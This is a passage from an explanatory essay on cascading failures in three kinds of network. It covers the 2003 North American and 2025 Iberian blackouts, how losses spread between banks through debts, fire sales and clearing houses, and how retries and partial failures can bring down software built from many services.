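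A more general objection is that such models omit the physics of real grids. Brummitt and colleagues acknowledge that sand does not obey the laws of electric circuits or flow from power stations to customers. In partial defense of the models, Kornbluth and colleagues compared Motter and Lai's shortest-path rule with simplified equations for real power flow and found similar patterns of blackout sizes. This suggests that the exact rule matters less than the spare capacity, the layout of the network and the speed of failure. But the simplified equations leave out changes in voltage. The omission makes little difference when overloaded lines spread a blackout, as in North America in 2003, but it means the equations cannot reproduce a cascade spread by voltage changes, like the one in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

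### The North American blackout of 2003

On August 14, 2003, alarm software stopped working in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, without the operators realizing it. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut down, and each loss shifted more power onto the remaining lines. The operators did not understand how weak their grid had become, and they did not cut demand to relieve it.

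The failure then spread from Ohio to Michigan, and on to Ontario and New York. About 50 million people lost power in what Brummitt and colleagues call the largest blackout in North American history. The early failures were slow enough for people to step in, but because the alarms were silent, the operators didn't use that time. As at Three Mile Island, they lacked information about the state of their own system.

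### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On April 28, 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within about 90 seconds. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, had a panel of 49 experts investigate. Their *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the event as the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that equipment lowers the voltage around it when it absorbs reactive power and raises it when it supplies reactive power. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power and a lightly loaded one supplies it, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry less. Reactive power also travels poorly over long distances, so each part of the grid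 needs its own voltage control.

The trouble began half an hour earlier, when power, voltage and frequency swung up and down in two episodes. A faulty response in a power plant's electronics caused one, and the other was a familiar pattern in which Iberian generators swing against those in eastern Europe. Operators reconnected idle lines, reduced exports to France and switched off some reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. These steps stopped the swings but also reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage. At 12:32 the voltage was still within its limits.

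Then it began to rise quickly. Equipment "trips" when it disconnects itself automatically, and three large groups of trips followed within about 20 seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and cuts off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, with a loss of 727 MW |
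| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the Iberian grid collapses |

*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) reports that the plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. When they disconnected, that absorption stopped. The lines were also carrying less power and so absorbed less reactive power themselves, which raised the voltage further and tripped more plants. The load on the lines fell as the blackout spread, the opposite of what happens in the three-line example, so a model that checks only for overloaded lines would have missed the danger.

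The voltage on the main grid near Granada also gave little warning, since it was 417.9 kilovolts just before the transformer tripped, well under Spain's limit of 435. But the device that triggered the trip measured the voltage on the other side of the transformer. Albustami and Taha therefore argue that operators need to estimate the voltage at each protective device and check whether one trip would set off others before any control could respond.

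### Why nothing held the voltage down

About 70% of Spain's generation that day came from wind and solar plants, and most of them did not respond to voltage. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to the power they produced, so when their output fell, their absorption fell too, regardless of the voltage. Albustami and Taha estimate that the 500 MW reduction before the first large trip removed about 100 megavars of absorption. The plants' electronics could have controlled voltage, as similar equipment already did in Portugal, but Spain was not yet using this ability.

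Conventional plants were supposed to do the job instead, but only ten were available, and few of those were in the southwest, where most of the wind and solar plants were. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, several large conventional generators met their required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time, and they paid no penalty for falling short.

The reactors could also have helped, but operators switched them by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected, partly because operators had disconnected some during the earlier swings, when the voltage was low, and nobody had time to reconnect the rest. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when the grid is short of power,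 could not stop a cascade caused by high voltage.

Disconnecting protected each plant from high voltage, which can damage equipment, so it made sense for the plant's owner. But each disconnection raised the voltage for the plants still connected, and the whole system collapsed even though most of its equipment was undamaged. Some plants also disconnected sooner than the rules allowed, and Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten trips broke the requirements. Stricter compliance would probably have helped but left little room for error, because Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, and some plants were required to stay connected only up to that level.

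This complicates the case for local control. A plant that adjusts its reactive power in response to voltage eases the strain on its neighbors, while a plant that disconnects adds to it. Both responses are fast, local and automatic, so Leveson and colleagues' doubt about local authority applies to equipment as well as to people.

### Competing explanations

The panel rejected the explanation many people first gave for the blackout, a lack of inertia. Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to keep turning at a steady speed, and wind and solar plants mostly lack it. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with Europe "even with significantly higher inertia values". Bialek argues that Spain added wind and solar plants faster than it adapted its methods of control, but he does not blame renewable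 energy as such.

The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), emphasized that a series of circumstances had gone far beyond what the N-1 criterion covers. That may be true, but it is a weak defense, because Digital Substation reports that the grid had passed its N-1 checks that morning and still collapsed. The checks did not measure the margin that mattered. Red Eléctrica also has an interest in how the collapse is explained. In April 2026, Spain's competition regulator opened investigations into it and several power companies, and Bialek reported no results as of August.

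In some ways this was a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because the panel found no single cause and the steps that damped the swings helped create the dangerous voltage. But as with the Patriot software, some people understood much of the problem before it did the most harm. Power Magazine notes that the panel found root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeastern Europe. Portugal was already using one of the main remedies.

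### The boundary with France

The failure barely crossed the French border. When the Iberian grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe, protective devices disconnected the lines between Spain and France. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that France lost only about 7 MW of demand and that one nuclear plant tripped. ENTSO-E found no disturbance in the rest of Europe.

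None of Portugal's generators had tripped before 12:33:18, and its voltage control was better than Spain's, but its grid was so closely tied to Spain's that it collapsed a few seconds later. Good practice in one part of a network is therefore not enough if a failing neighbor can bring it down before the two are disconnected.

Separation also prevents a grid from drawing power from its neighbors. In Iberia, the power shortage kept growing after the alternating-current lines to France disconnected. The remaining direct-current link slightly worsened the shortage by sending power out of Spain for a few more seconds, because operators had set it to a constant flow during the earlier swings. It is unclear whether stronger links to France would have prevented the blackout or only spread it further. The panel's simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power within Spain would have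 been a safer remedy.

The same connections helped restore power after the collapse. Crews tried to restart several Spanish regions from their own power stations, but this failed in places such as Galicia and Andalusia, which had to wait for power from neighboring areas. France and Morocco supplied power to help restart the Spanish grid, which reconnected Portugal to the European system at 6:36 that evening. Failed phone systems at some power plants and local distribution companies slowed the work, a mild case of the mutual dependence that Buldyrev and colleagues had modeled. Portugal had its full grid back shortly after midnight, and Spain by about four in the morning.

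## Financial networks, where links absorb small losses and spread large ones

Banks lend to one another partly to protect themselves against ordinary bad luck, such as a day when many customers withdraw money from one bank but not from the rest. When a bank fails, its losses move along these links to other banks, much as the load from a power line that shuts down moves to other lines. Jackson and Pernoud (2020), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*, cite an estimate that American bank holding companies have 23% of their assets and 48% of their liabilities within the US financial system.

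### How one bank's failure reaches others

A bank's capital is the value of what it owns minus what it owes. A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 96 has capital of 4, so it becomes insolvent if its assets lose more than 4% of their value. Capital absorbs a bank's losses roughly as spare capacity absorbs extra load on a power line.

Failures spread most directly through unpaid debts. When a bank fails, the banks that lent to it lose some of their money, and any bank whose loss exceeds its capital fails too. Jackson and Pernoud point out that insolvency also destroys value, because bankruptcy is expensive and the failed bank stops lending and investing. The total damage can therefore be much greater than the first loss.

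A failure also spreads through forced sales, or fire sales. A bank in trouble sells assets quickly, which lowers their price. Every other bank that holds similar assets becomes poorer, even if it never dealt with the first one, and may have to sell too. The Spanish power plants that disconnected to protect themselves had a similar effect on their neighbors. Stock exchanges sometimes halt trading to interrupt such a slide.

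A small loss of capital is enough to get banks into this trouble. In the model in *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008), each bank has capital equal to 4% of its assets and keeps 80% of its assets in mortgages and other investments outside the banking system. The price of these investments falls by 10% when banks sell a tenth of the total. A 5% price fall would wipe out every bank's capital, because 5% of 80% is 4%. Banks would cause that fall by selling only about 5% of the total.

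The remaining danger is that lenders withdraw. Banks often borrow for short periods to fund loans that last for years. If lenders refuse to renew, even a solvent bank can run out of cash. It may then call in its loans to other banks, which do the same. Lenders may also stop lending to a healthy bank merely because it resembles one that failed.

*Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011) compares these three mechanisms. In its model, losses from unpaid debts shrink as they spread, because the failed bank's lenders share them. Fire sales do more damage as more banks fail, and loan withdrawals do not weaken as they pass from bank to bank.

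### Working out who can pay

When one bank cannot pay in full, it may be hard to say how much anyone else will receive, because banks can owe one another in circles. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, dealt with this by calculating all the payments at once. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) sets out their three requirements: a bank pays no more than it has, it keeps nothing for its owners until it has paid its debts in full, and a bank that cannot pay in full divides what it has among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them.

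In symbols, the total that bank *i* pays is

*p*ᵢ = min( *p̄*ᵢ , *c*ᵢ + Σⱼ *a*ⱼᵢ *p*ⱼ ).

Here *p̄*ᵢ is the total that bank *i* owes, and *c*ᵢ is the money it has from outside the network. The last term adds up what bank *i* receives from other banks, where *p*ⱼ is the total that bank *j* pays and *a*ⱼᵢ is the share of bank *j*'s debts owed to bank *i*. Eisenberg and Noe proved that at least one set of payments always satisfies this rule, and that under mild conditions only one does.

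Suppose bank X owes 12 to bank Y, while Y owes 6 to X and 6 to Z. X also has 6 in outside money and Y has 1. If both pay in full, X has 6 + 6 = 12 and Y has 1 + 12 = 13, so both can meet their debts. Now suppose X's outside money falls to 3. Even if Y paid in full, X would have only 9 to pay with. That would leave Y with 10, less than the 12 it owes, so X would receive less than 6 and could pay Y even less. The payments settle with X paying 7 and Y paying 8, split equally between X and Z.

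X now leaves 5 of its debt unpaid and Y leaves 4, a total of 9, although the original loss was 3. Y's owners bear 1 of that loss and Z bears 2. Circular debts can make a loss look several times larger than it is.

The rule leaves out bankruptcy costs, which would make the real loss larger. The money can also be divided in other ways. *Control of Dynamic Financial Networks (The Extended Version)* (2022) reports that no longer requiring proportional payments can significantly reduce the impact of a financial shock.

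### Six banks and two sizes of loss

Economists have disagreed about whether more links make banks safer. As Gai and Kapadia recount, Allen and Gale (2000) compared different ways of linking four banks. When every bank held deposits with every other, each took a small loss and the losses spread no further. When each bank dealt with only a few others, a troubled bank's neighbors took heavy losses and could fail, passing losses on to their own neighbors. Other economists compared failure to an epidemic, in which every extra link is another route for infection.

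*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that both views can be right, depending on the size of the loss. For example, six banks might each have capital of 10, with any loss beyond a bank's capital falling equally on the banks linked to it. The six could all be linked to one another, or they could form two separate groups of three.

If one bank loses 40, its own capital absorbs 10 and the banks linked to it bear the other 30. When all six banks are linked, the other five lose 6 each and survive. When banks are linked only in groups of three, the other two in the group lose 15 each, which is more than their capital, so all three fail.

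If the bank loses 70 instead, other banks must absorb 60. With all six linked, the other five lose 12 each, and every bank fails. With two groups of three, the three banks in the affected group fail and the other three lose nothing.

| Loss at one bank | Failures with all six linked | Failures in two groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or less | 0 | 0 |
| More than 10, up to 30 | 1 | 1 |
| More than 30, up to 60 | 1 | 3 |
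| More than 60 | 6 | 3 |

The fully linked system goes from one failure to six when the loss passes 60, the combined capital of all the banks. Acemoglu and colleagues derive the same kind of threshold for *n* banks:

ε* = *n*(*a* − *v*),

where *a* is what a bank earns in a normal period and *v* is what it must pay to depositors, workers and others who have first claim on its money. The difference is what each bank has to spare. Among networks in which all banks have equal total debts and claims, the fully linked one has the fewest failures below the threshold, but above it no network has more. A ring, in which each bank borrows from only one other, does badly on both sides. In a ring of the six banks, a loss of 40 would use up the capital of four banks, one after another.

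The example assumes that the debts between banks are large enough to pass these losses on. A bank cannot lose 30 through another's failure unless it lent that bank at least 30. If no bank had lent more than 9 to any other, a single default could not use up a bank's capital of 10. The United States adopted limits of this kind after the 2008 financial crisis, though several defaults together can still ruin a bank that stays within them. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that scaling up all the debts between banks makes any such network more fragile. Debts between real banks had been growing fast before the crisis. Haldane and May suggest that claims within the financial system may account for up to two thirds of the growth in banks' balance sheets over recent decades.

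Separating the banks into groups saves three of them by leaving more of the loss with outside creditors, such as depositors. When one bank loses 70, the six linked banks absorb 60 and their outside creditors lose 10. In the groups, three banks absorb 30 and the outside creditors lose 40. Separation is worthwhile if each bank failure does a lot of further damage, as Acemoglu and colleagues assume by having failed banks abandon profitable projects, but less so if depositors lose their savings.

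The threshold also falls when several banks suffer losses at once, from 60 for one bank to 30 each for two. If two of the six banks lose 40 each, all six fail in the fully linked system, because the total of 80 exceeds their combined capital. In the system split into groups, three banks fail if both losses occur in the same group, and all six fail if the losses occur in different groups. A weakness that many banks share is therefore especially dangerous, because it uses up the capital that the links were meant to pool.

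The change from safest to most fragile is more gradual if troubled banks can raise money by selling part of their investments. Spreading debts more evenly also does not always help, even when losses are small. In one example from Acemoglu and colleagues, a bank that owes equal amounts to its two neighbors causes both to fail by a narrow margin, whereas a slightly uneven split would have caused only one to fail.

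### Why wide failures can be rare

Acemoglu and colleagues started from a loss of a given size, while Gai and Kapadia asked how often the failure of one random bank would spread. They simulated 1,000 banks with random links. Each bank had lent 20% of its assets to other banks, divided equally among its borrowers, and had capital equal to 4% of its assets. In each run, they wiped out one bank's outside investments and assumed that lenders recovered nothing from a failed bank. They did 1,000 runs for each average number of links per bank and counted the runs in which more than 5% of banks failed.

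With an average of three or four links per bank, the failure spread widely in about 80% of runs. With more than eight, it spread widely in at most five runs out of a thousand, but every bank failed in those runs.

Suppose two banks lend the same share of their assets, one to four other banks and the other to ten, in equal amounts. When one borrower fails, the first bank loses 5% of its assets, which is more than its capital. The second loses 2%, so it can survive one such failure but not three. More links therefore make a failure unlikely to start spreading. But if several banks do fail, the survivors have probably lent to more than one of them, and the combined losses can make them fail too.

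A failure travels far only if each vulnerable bank it reaches leads, on average, to more than one other vulnerable bank, as in the branching process used for blackouts. Extra links create more paths but leave fewer banks that a single default could ruin. Wide failures therefore happen only when the number of links is in a middle range, because there are too few paths below that range and too few vulnerable banks above it. In *Solvency distress contagion risk*, Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson (2021) separately found that the danger rises and then falls as links increase, and that the sparse, uneven networks typical of real banks are particularly prone to contagion.

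As with power grids, a long record of stability is weak evidence that a financial system is safe. Gai and Kapadia (2010) drew this lesson from the years before 2007, when the system withstood some fairly large shocks. Two losses of the same size can have very different effects depending on where they hit, and a recession that erodes every bank's capital can make a previously safe system vulnerable.

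The simulated banks were all the same size, and lenders recovered nothing from a failed bank, which is a harsh assumption. When lenders could recover some of their money, widespread failures became less likely, but the general pattern remained.

### Which banks are most dangerous to lose

Real financial networks have hubs, a few banks with very many links. *Mapping systemic risk* (2014) finds that in such networks, the number of failures caused by a single shock is distributed as unevenly as the links, so most shocks do little harm and a few do a great deal.

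The number of links is still an unreliable guide to which bank matters most, as Motter and Lai found for power grids. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a measure called harmonic distance. Start at bank *i* and move to one of the banks that owe it money, choosing each with a probability proportional to its debt. Keep moving in the same way until you arrive at the troubled bank *j*. The harmonic distance is the average number of moves this takes:

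*m*ᵢⱼ = 1 + Σ (*y*ᵢₖ / *y*) × *m*ₖⱼ,

where *y*ᵢₖ is what bank *k* owes bank *i*, *y* is the total that other banks owe to each bank, and the sum covers every bank *k* except *j*. If bank *j* suffers a loss above the threshold, all banks within a certain distance of it fail. The most dangerous bank to lose is the one closest to all the others by this measure.

Regulators traditionally tried to give every bank the same small chance of failure, such as 0.1%. Haldane and May argue that they should instead require more capital at banks whose failure would do more harm to the rest. They borrow the idea from epidemic control, where it makes sense to focus on the people who would infect the most others. To do this, regulators would need a good map of who owes what to whom, which they did not have in 2008.

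### When every bank diversifies in the same way

A bank can lower its own risk by holding many kinds of assets. But if every bank does this, they all end up with the same assets and can fail together. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale and colleagues, 2011) studies this conflict between each bank's safety and the system's.

Haldane and May illustrate it with *N* banks and *N* unrelated kinds of asset. Each asset has a probability ε of falling far enough to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. If every bank holds a different asset, the chance that they all fail is ε^*N*. If every bank holds an equal share of every asset, the banks are identical, so either all of them fail or none does. The chance that they all fail is then

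*N*^*N* × ε^*N* / *N*!

The table works this out for two banks when ε is 10%.

| | Each bank holds one asset | Both banks hold half of each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular bank fails | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that at least one fails | 19% | 2% |
| Chance that both fail | 1% | 2% |

Diversifying makes each bank five times less likely to fail but doubles the chance that both will fail. This is because a very large fall in one asset combined with a fairly large fall in the other ruins both banks if they diversify, but only one if each specializes in a different asset.

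Diversification still looks like the better choice in this example, unless losing both banks does more than eighteen times as much harm as losing one. That is possible, because a surviving bank can take over a failed bank's customers, which can't happen if every bank fails. With five banks, the chance of losing all of them is 26 times higher when they diversify, though still tiny. The calculation assumes that the assets are unrelated. If they tend to fall together, diversification protects each bank much less than its managers expect.

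Banks have other reasons to become alike. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* notes that governments are more likely to rescue banks that fail together, which rewards them for taking the same risks. A bank also has no reason to consider the danger its choices create for others. In the years before 2008, banks increasingly relied on the same short-term funding, bought the same complex securities and estimated their risks with the same methods.

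Banks also tend to lend to similar banks, according to research cited by Jackson and Pernoud, so a fall in asset prices weakens both lender and borrower. If the borrower fails, the lender loses its loan just as the borrower's forced sales lower the value of the lender's assets, though any one of these losses might have been harmless alone.

Financial firms that judge risk in the same way can get into trouble together even when no debts link them. *A simulation of the insurance industry* examines insurers that use the same risk models, and warns that similar portfolios may make a sell-off worse. Similarly, if lenders all used one AI model to approve loans, a mistake in the model would lead them all to make the same bad loans. The company that supplied the model would be a hub that doesn't appear on any map of debts.

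### What spread the crisis of 2008

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. In the speech *Rethinking the financial network*, Haldane (2009) recalls that people believed Lehman was a party to about $5 trillion of credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. The net payouts came to only about $5 billion, and Haldane thought the direct losses from Lehman's failure would probably be modest.

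The indirect damage was much greater. Banks hoarded cash because they feared lending to others that might be in trouble, and the market for default swaps froze. By April 2009 the International Monetary Fund had cut its forecast of world growth for that year by more than five percentage points, though not all of this was because of Lehman.

Other evidence also suggests that unpaid debts were not the main danger. Gai and Kapadia cite studies that simulated the failure of a single bank, using actual or estimated data on lending between banks. The studies found fairly little scope for contagion in the United States and Britain, and somewhat more in Germany and the Netherlands. Haldane and May consider falling asset prices "almost surely more important" than unpaid debts, and report that many people blame the withdrawal of loans most of all.

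Losses from defaults were small partly because governments rescued some of the firms whose default might have done the most harm, including the insurer AIG. *A simulation of the insurance industry* cites a case in which direct links almost brought down the insurance system. In this episode, known as the LMX spiral, companies that insure insurers had passed their risks to one another.

Debts between banks also mattered in 2008 because nobody knew who owed money to whom. A bank that could not tell who had lost money when Lehman failed had good reason to stop lending to anyone. This resembles the interactive complexity that Perrow described, except that the hidden links caused harm through fear of losses as well as through actual losses.

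The mechanisms also strengthen one another. In the six-bank example, a loss of 40 caused no other bank to fail when all six were linked. Suppose falling prices have already cost each bank 4, leaving it with capital of 6. The same loss of 40 now leaves 34 for the other five banks to bear, or 6.8 each, and all six fail. A model that includes only unpaid debts will therefore overestimate the loss the network can absorb.

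Some scientists doubted that such simple models should guide policy. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets* quotes the physicist Neil Johnson, who wanted the models to pass rigorous statistical tests before anyone based recommendations on them. This is a fair objection to using the models' exact numbers, but a weaker one to the general claim that links can both absorb and spread losses, because several models with different assumptions produce this result.

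### Clearing houses as deliberate hubs

One response to the crisis was to make part of the financial system more centralized. A central clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade, so each bank deals with the clearing house instead of with the other bank. Haldane and May describe this as replacing a tangle of links with a single hub and its spokes.

The main benefit of a clearing house is netting, or canceling debts that offset one another. Suppose bank X owes Y 10, Y owes Z 10 and Z owes X 10. Each bank owes as much as it is owed, so a clearing house can cancel all three debts, and X's failure then costs the others nothing. Netting can even prevent defaults that have no real cause. Acemoglu and colleagues mention a special case in which two solvent banks owe each other the same amount and both default because each is waiting for the other to pay. Banks can also cancel redundant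 contracts without a clearing house. According to Haldane and May, netting of various kinds removed around $25 trillion of credit default swaps between December 2007 and early 2011.

A clearing house that handles only one kind of contract can undo some of this. Suppose bank X owes bank Y 10 on interest-rate contracts and Y owes X 10 on default swaps. If the banks settle directly, the two debts cancel. If a clearing house takes over only the swaps, Y owes 10 to the clearing house while X still owes 10 to Y. If X then fails, Y could lose 10, whereas it would have lost nothing under direct settlement. Clearing therefore works best when one institution handles many kinds of contract for many banks, but that institution's failure would then do more damage.

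A clearing house can see all the trades that pass through it, so it can tell which members are in trouble when the members themselves cannot. It usually requires members to post collateral and pay into a common fund that covers losses the collateral does not. This protects everyone else when one ordinary member fails. But a clearing house that shares a loss equally among its members behaves like the six fully linked banks. It absorbs losses up to the members' combined resources, but larger losses can spread to every member at once.

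Haldane and May accept central clearing only if the clearing house is extremely robust. A clearing house can make itself more robust by asking its members for more collateral when prices swing. But members may have to sell assets to raise the cash, which lowers prices further and weakens the banks whose payments the clearing house depends on.

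## Software split into services, and overloads that outlast their cause

Power grids and banking networks took decades to grow into their present shape, but a software company can choose how far to divide its product, and may reverse the choice a few years later. The options range from a monolith, a single program that developers build and release as a whole, to microservices, many small programs that call one another over a network. An online shop built as a monolith handles search, payment and delivery in one program. A shop built from microservices has a separate program for each, and a single order may pass through dozens of programs.

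Companies often run many identical copies of a monolith on separate machines, so losing one machine does little harm, but every copy has the same bugs. Microservices divide the work instead of repeating it, and this changes how the shop fails.

| | Monolith | Microservices |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | A crash or memory leak in one function can stop all the others | Services that don't need the failed one can keep working |
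| Debugging | Engineers follow a request through one program | Engineers piece together a request's path from the records of many programs |
| Partial failure | Uncommon, because the functions usually run and stop together | Common, and a caller often can't tell a dead service from a slow one |
| Recovery | Restart the program or go back to the previous version | Restart only the failed service, though a backlog of calls may be waiting for it |

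Partial failure is the least familiar of these problems because it seldom arises inside a single program. Suppose the order service sends the payment service a request to charge a card and gets no reply. The request may have been lost, or the charge may have gone through and the reply been lost. Trying again could charge the customer twice, while giving up could lose the sale.

### The arithmetic of needing every part

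Suppose developers split the shop into 30 services, each available 99.9% of the time, and every order needs all 30. If the services fail independently, the shop can take orders 0.999^30 = 97.0% of the time. That means about 259 hours of outage a year, compared with about 9 hours for a single program with the same availability as each service.

The comparison makes microservices look a little worse than they are. A monolith with the same 30 functions, each as likely to fail and each able to crash the whole program, would also be down for about 259 hours. The downtime comes from needing all 30 functions at once. Splitting the program adds to it by putting a network between them, but also gives developers the chance to keep the program running without some of them.

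AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business) uses the term "hard dependency" for a service whose interruption also interrupts the service that calls it. A shop can't sell anything without its payment service, but it can do without product recommendations. If only five of the 30 services are hard dependencies, the shop can take orders 99.5% of the time. For about 216 hours a year, at least one of the other 25 will be down, but customers will just see a plainer page. Developers have to design this behavior, which is called graceful degradation.

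A fallback is a simpler substitute, such as yesterday's list of bestsellers, that takes over when a service fails. If all 30 services are necessary but each has a fallback that works 99% of the time, a given function is lost only when both the service and its fallback fail, which happens 0.001% of the time.

| Arrangement | Availability | Outage per year |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 99.9% | 9 hours |
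| 30 services, all necessary | 97.0% | 259 hours |
| 30 services, 5 necessary | 99.5% | 44 hours |
| 30 services, all necessary, each with a fallback | 99.97% | 2.6 hours |

These figures assume that services fail independently. A shared cause of failure can lower the downtime in one row and raise it in another. If the 30 necessary services always failed at the same time, the shop would be down for only 9 hours a year instead of 259. But if each fallback relied on the same database as the service it replaced, the two would tend to fail together, and much of the benefit in the last row would disappear. AWS's *Availability with dependencies* therefore treats multiplied availabilities as a rough order of magnitude, useful mainly as a reason to depend on fewer things.

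The arithmetic also counts a service as either working or down, but a slow service can do more damage than one that is down. Suppose a server can handle 200 requests at once. It receives 1,000 a second and finishes each in a tenth of a second, so about 100 are in progress at any time. One request in ten needs a currency converter, which suddenly starts taking ten seconds to answer. Those requests alone would now need 1,000 places (100 a second × 10 seconds). The server fills up in about a second, and then the other 900 requests a second have to wait too, even though they don't use the converter. If the converter had been down and refused calls immediately, nine requests out of ten would have gone through.

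Engineers at the video company Netflix described this danger in *Fault Tolerance in a High Volume, Distributed System* (2012). One slow dependency could block their whole system in seconds or less. They concluded that each application had to protect itself rather than rely on the infrastructure underneath.

### Companies that split their software and companies that merged it

Netflix is the usual example of a company that gained from microservices. It already had many services when it found that it needed Hystrix, a software library it wrote to limit how long a caller waits, stop calls to a failing service (an early software circuit breaker) and supply a fallback. Dice's *Netflix Gives Data Center Tools to Fail* (2012) quotes the company's report of a "dramatic improvement in uptime and resilience" from using Hystrix. Netflix was praising its own tool and gave no figures. The reported improvement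 is also evidence for isolating services from one another, which is a separate step from splitting software into services.

In 2023, a team at Amazon Prime Video instead merged separate components into one process. Its software checked live video streams for defects, and the components converted the video, looked for defects and coordinated the work. According to FAUN.dev's *Scaling up the Prime Video audio/video monitoring service*, merging them meant the team no longer had to store video frames between steps. Hasnain's *Scaling up the Prime Video audio/video monitoring service* quotes the team's statement that the change cut infrastructure costs by over 90% and let the software handle thousands of streams.

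Cockcroft, an engineer who had worked at both Netflix and Amazon, thought that the many readers who took this as a verdict against microservices had missed the point. The team had quickly built a first version from ready-made parts and then optimized it once it knew what it needed, as Cockcroft had recommended for years. The merger is also better evidence about cost than about failure. The team said that resilience improved, but the 90% saving is evidence of how much it had been spending to pass frames between components.

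Prime Video still uses distributed systems elsewhere. According to InfoQ's *How Amazon Prime Video Delivers 99.999% Availability While Reducing Costs* (2023), its live streaming combines redundant components to reach 99.999% availability, or about five minutes of outage a year. Viewers can't watch the match if the stream stops, but they probably wouldn't notice a failed defect checker.

### Why spare parts did not prevent outages

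*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) covers 597 outages at 32 popular online services between 2009 and 2015, based on 1,247 news stories and company reports. In an average year, 25 of the 32 services fell short of 99.9% availability. The true number may be higher, because companies did not report every outage.

Most reports gave no cause. Among the causes that companies gave, upgrades were the most common, at 16%, followed by network failures and bugs at 15% each, configuration mistakes at 10% and excess load at 9%. Failures in other services accounted for another 8%. One Microsoft Azure outage reportedly affected 52 other services. The technology has changed a lot since 2015, so these percentages are out of date, but the explanation for them still holds up.

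These services had spare parts at almost every level, and Gunawi and colleagues studied why they still went down. They found that a spare helps only if the system notices the failure, the switch to the spare goes correctly, and the spare itself works. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, all three succeed only about 86% of the time, by the same multiplication as for the 30 services. Each step failed in practice. One company monitored surges in ordinary requests but not in logins, and a surge in logins brought its service down. Another switched to a new data center whose caches (stores of recent answers that save the database repeated work) were still empty, and requests flooded the database. In a third case, several servers lost contact with the same dead machine and all developed the same memory leak.

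Sometimes the repair itself caused the next outage. When one service came back, millions of users reconnected at once and knocked it over again.

More recent data suggest that layers of software can also hide failures from users. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025), which gathers reports from users and operators, shows that services people use directly failed less often than the infrastructure beneath them. If a service always failed when something it depended on failed, we would expect the opposite. Talluri and colleagues think this is probably because the upper layers tolerate faults in the lower ones. Some of the difference could also come from who reports the failures. During a GitHub failure in July 2020, for example, operators were already investigating at 4:06 a.m. GMT, but no users complained until Europe woke up.

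### Overloads that keep themselves going

The returning users were retrying, as most software does when it gets no answer. A retry usually succeeds, because most faults are brief, but it adds work when the system is least able to handle it.

Layers of services multiply the effect. Suppose a web page calls an order service, which calls a payment service, which calls a database, and each of the three callers tries up to three times. If the database fails every time, a single request reaches it 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times. If each try fails independently with probability *p*, the average number of tries is

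1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*²⁶ = (1 − *p*²⁷)/(1 − *p*),

which is the series for a spreading blackout, cut off after 27 terms.

| Chance that a try fails | Average tries per request |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.4 |
| 100% | 27 |

Retries therefore add almost no load while the database is healthy, and an engineer who measures the traffic on a normal day won't see the danger.

Suppose a service can answer 500 requests a second and normally gets 300. A fault slows it down for a minute and a queue builds up. Callers give up waiting and send their requests again. Once every request arrives twice, the service faces 600 a second, more than it can answer. Engineers fix the fault, and the service's capacity goes back to 500. But the queue is still long, so answers come too late and callers keep sending every request twice. The service still gets 600 requests a second, although real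 demand never rose above 300.

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) calls this pattern a metastable failure, an overload that keeps itself going after its trigger has gone. In the example of the three power lines, the load on the day determined whether the city kept its power. Here the same demand of 300 can result in either normal service or collapse, depending on what happened earlier.

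The service would be safe if demand stayed below 250, because even doubled it would be under 500. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, put this as a general threshold,

*C*_stable = *C* / (*w*_L × *w*_C),

where *C* is normal capacity, *w*_L is the most that the feedback can multiply the load, and *w*_C is the most that it can divide the capacity. Below the threshold the system always recovers once the trigger is gone. Above it the system is vulnerable, and a big enough or long enough shock can tip it over. With up to three tries per request instead of two, the safe level in the example drops from 250 to 167. With unlimited retries there is no safe level at all.

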